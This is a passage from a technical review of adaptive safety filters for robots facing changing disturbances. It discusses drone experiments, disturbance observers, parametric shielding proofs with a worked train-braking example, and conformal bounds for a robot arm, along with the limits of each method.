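In the hardware tests, the maximum disturbance was 0.75 m/s². If the drone measures a disturbance of 0.15 m/s², rising at 0.3 m/s² per second, it has two seconds to return. If the disturbance rises at the maximum rate of 1.5 m/s² per second, the drone has 0.4 seconds. Close to the maximum disturbance, the safe set is only slightly larger than the fallback region.

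Tonkens and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated city with wind that grew stronger towards the bottom of the streets. The drone made decisions 40 times per second but measured the wind only four times per second. The table shows results from 50 runs per filter, with ten goals in each run. The naive filters switch between values precomputed for different constant bounds, and the worst-case filter assumes the maximum disturbance everywhere.

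| Filter | How its values were computed | Runs with a violation | Average closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Naive | neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| Worst-case | grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Space2Time | grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Space2Time | neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

The worst-case filter was safe, but the drone often stayed in its starting area. With safety values from a grid, Space2Time got much closer to the goals and had one violation in 50 runs, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 9%. With values from a neural network, its violation rate was 34%, largely because of errors in the learned values, since many of the violations happened where there was no wind. Allowing for changes in the disturbance is therefore effective, but it can't make up for inaccurate safety values.

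The hardware tests used a Crazyflie quadcopter, whose six state variables made the neural network necessary. The drone flew between stacks of boxes and completed all five flights with Space2Time, compared with one of five with the naive filter. Five flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Instead of using real wind, the program added artificial disturbances to the velocity measurements, partly because the airflow at the edge of a fan changed so abruptly that it destabilised the drone. The method assumes that disturbances don't change this suddenly, but the fan shows that they realistically can.

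The version that Tonkens and colleagues tested gives up part of the guarantee. Always assuming the maximum rate of increase would be safe if the filter's values were exact, but it would be very conservative, so their filter uses the rate it has recently measured. A drone that flies level above the streets measures almost no change in the wind, so the filter's rate is too low when the drone begins to dive. In the hardware tests, the program sampled the disturbance every 0.2 seconds, and the disturbance could rise by 0.3 m/s², or 40% of its maximum, between samples. To limit this problem, the filter never assumes a rate so low that the time to return exceeds five seconds.

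### A bound that can safely shrink

A bound can shrink without losing its guarantee if it already allows for everything the disturbance could do next. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, achieve this by assuming known limits on the disturbance and on its rate of change. A disturbance observer is a program that estimates the disturbance by comparing the predicted motion with the actual one. They prove that after t seconds, the error of this estimate is at most

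e^(−λt) δ + (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

where δ is the limit on the disturbance, r is the limit on its rate of change and λ is the observer's gain. With δ = 1 m/s², r = 0.2 m/s² per second and λ = 4 per second, the bound starts at 1 m/s², falls to 0.07 m/s² after one second and approaches 0.05 m/s². A later gust can't exceed it as long as the gust builds up no faster than r.

For the final safe region, van Wijk and colleagues require a fallback policy that withstands the full disturbance limit δ, so the policy remains valid whatever the observer estimates. The observer's benefit depends on how slowly the disturbance changes. If r were 4 m/s² per second, the bound would stay at 1 m/s² and the observer would add nothing. A higher gain would lower the bound, but the proof assumes exact state measurements, and a high gain amplifies the noise of real sensors.

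### One proof for every parameter value

An engineer can prove safety once, with the bound as a symbol in the formulas, instead of solving the safety game for many bounds. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for shields proved safe this way. The engineer describes the system, its unknown quantities and how measurements can narrow them down. A theorem prover then checks that the shield is safe for every value of the bounds, so no further proof is needed while the system runs.

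In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point on a track with unknown slopes. Its brakes slow it at a rate B, and the slope at position x adds an acceleration f(x), which is positive downhill. The engineer knows that f never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre. Suppose B is 1 m/s², F is 0.5 m/s², k is 0.0005 m/s² per metre, and the train travels at 20 m/s.

1. Without measurements, the shield can count on a deceleration of only B − F, or 0.5 m/s². The train needs v²/(2 × 0.5), or 400 m, to stop.
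2. The train has measured the slope's effect 25 times over the last 100 m, and the average is zero. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². For an error probability of 10⁻⁸, the shield has to add 5.61 standard deviations of the average, or 0.112 m/s². It adds another 0.025 m/s² because the measurements come from an average of 50 m further back. The upper bound on f at the train's position is then about 0.137 m/s².
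3. The slope can get steeper before the train stops. Over 400 m, f can rise by 0.2 m/s², so it stays below 0.337 m/s² all the way.
4. The shield can therefore count on a deceleration of 0.663 m/s², which shortens the stopping distance to about 302 m.

A single measurement would be useless here because its noise allowance, 0.56 m/s², would exceed F. Averaging more measurements reduces the noise but includes some from further away. The bound stays valid even if the weights are chosen badly, though it becomes less useful, so the language lets a learned policy choose them.

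The policy must choose the weights without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable readings, and the lowest of 100 readings is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low. For a similar reason, the program can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Each new bound also uses part of a safety budget. With a budget of 10⁻⁶, the train could update its bound 100 times at 10⁻⁸ each. When the budget runs out, the shield can't use further measurements to update the bound, but the train remains safe.

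Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an entire run of any length is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, which is a much stronger guarantee than a 95% interval for each state. The guarantee still holds when the shield updates its bound on the slope. As the train moves, the shield raises the bound by k for every metre travelled, and the proof already allows for this increase. A measurement can only lower the bound, and lowering the bound can only enlarge the safe set, so an update never leaves the train outside the safe set.

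This works only if the unknown quantities stay the same. In another of their examples, the shield learns how strongly a train's brakes respond to a command. If rain later weakens the brakes, the shield keeps its old bound because it cannot loosen a bound once set. The statistical assumptions must also hold. If the sensor always reads 0.1 m/s² too low, the average is too low by the same amount, however many readings it includes. Feng and colleagues criticise shields based on Gaussian processes for relying on assumptions that are hard to check. The constant k in the train example is also hard to check, because it is a Lipschitz constant and measurements alone can't prove that it is large enough.

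### Conformal bounds from recent errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one without assuming a particular probability distribution. Suppose a robot has recorded 99 errors, and these and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error is at least 90%.

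Lin and colleagues use this method to correct their neural network's errors. They compared its predictions with the values from the grid at 10 million random points and found that after lowering every prediction by 0.49 m, no more than 1% would still be too optimistic. Reducing this share to 0.1% would require a correction of 0.99 m. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption here because the points are drawn at random from a fixed set of simulated environments. The correction doesn't cover errors in the estimated disturbance bound.

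Exchangeability is much harder to justify for a sequence of errors from a running robot. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) uses such a sequence to set the margin for a seven-joint Franka arm. A disturbance observer estimates the disturbance, and its accuracy depends on how fast the disturbance changes. The program therefore records recent rates of change and uses their 90% quantile, the value that 90% of them don't exceed, as the limit on that rate. A barrier function then allows for the resulting estimation error. The whole calculation runs 1,000 times per second.

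If someone attaches a payload to the arm, the rates before and after the change are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the window contains 100 rates, and the new ones are all larger than the old ones. The 90% quantile stays at the old level until 11 of the 100 rates are new, so the bound is too low for the first ten steps. When the payload comes off, the bound stays high for about 90 steps. The bound therefore rises faster than it falls, but it offers no protection at the moment the payload is attached. At 1,000 steps per second, the delay before it rises is only about 10 milliseconds, but this delay grows in proportion to the window's length.

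Liu and colleagues state that the arm stays in its safe set with at least 90% probability if the rates in the window are exchangeable. But the conformal bound covers each step separately, so the 90% doesn't apply to a whole run, just as with the one-step errors from the Robotarium. At 1,000 steps per second, a bound with 90% coverage may fail 100 times per second.

In the test on a real arm, the gripper had to stay on one side of a virtual wall. It crossed the wall when the barrier function had no disturbance compensation, and also when the barrier function used the observer without a margin. With the conformal margin, the gripper stayed on the correct side and could get closer to the wall than with either of two fixed margins, which covered 90% and 100% of earlier data. The conformal margin was usefully less restrictive, but the disturbance in this test came mainly from errors in the arm's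 model rather than from a sudden change.

Liu and colleagues did test a sudden change separately, by attaching a partly filled water bottle to the arm after 15 seconds. The sloshing water made the disturbance vary much faster. The observer kept the typical tracking error at about 4 mm over the whole run, compared with 14 mm without compensation. The test measured only how well the arm followed its path, so it doesn't show whether the arm would have crossed the virtual wall when the bottle was attached. The method also doesn't ensure that the motors are strong enough to satisfy the safety constraint after the margin grows.
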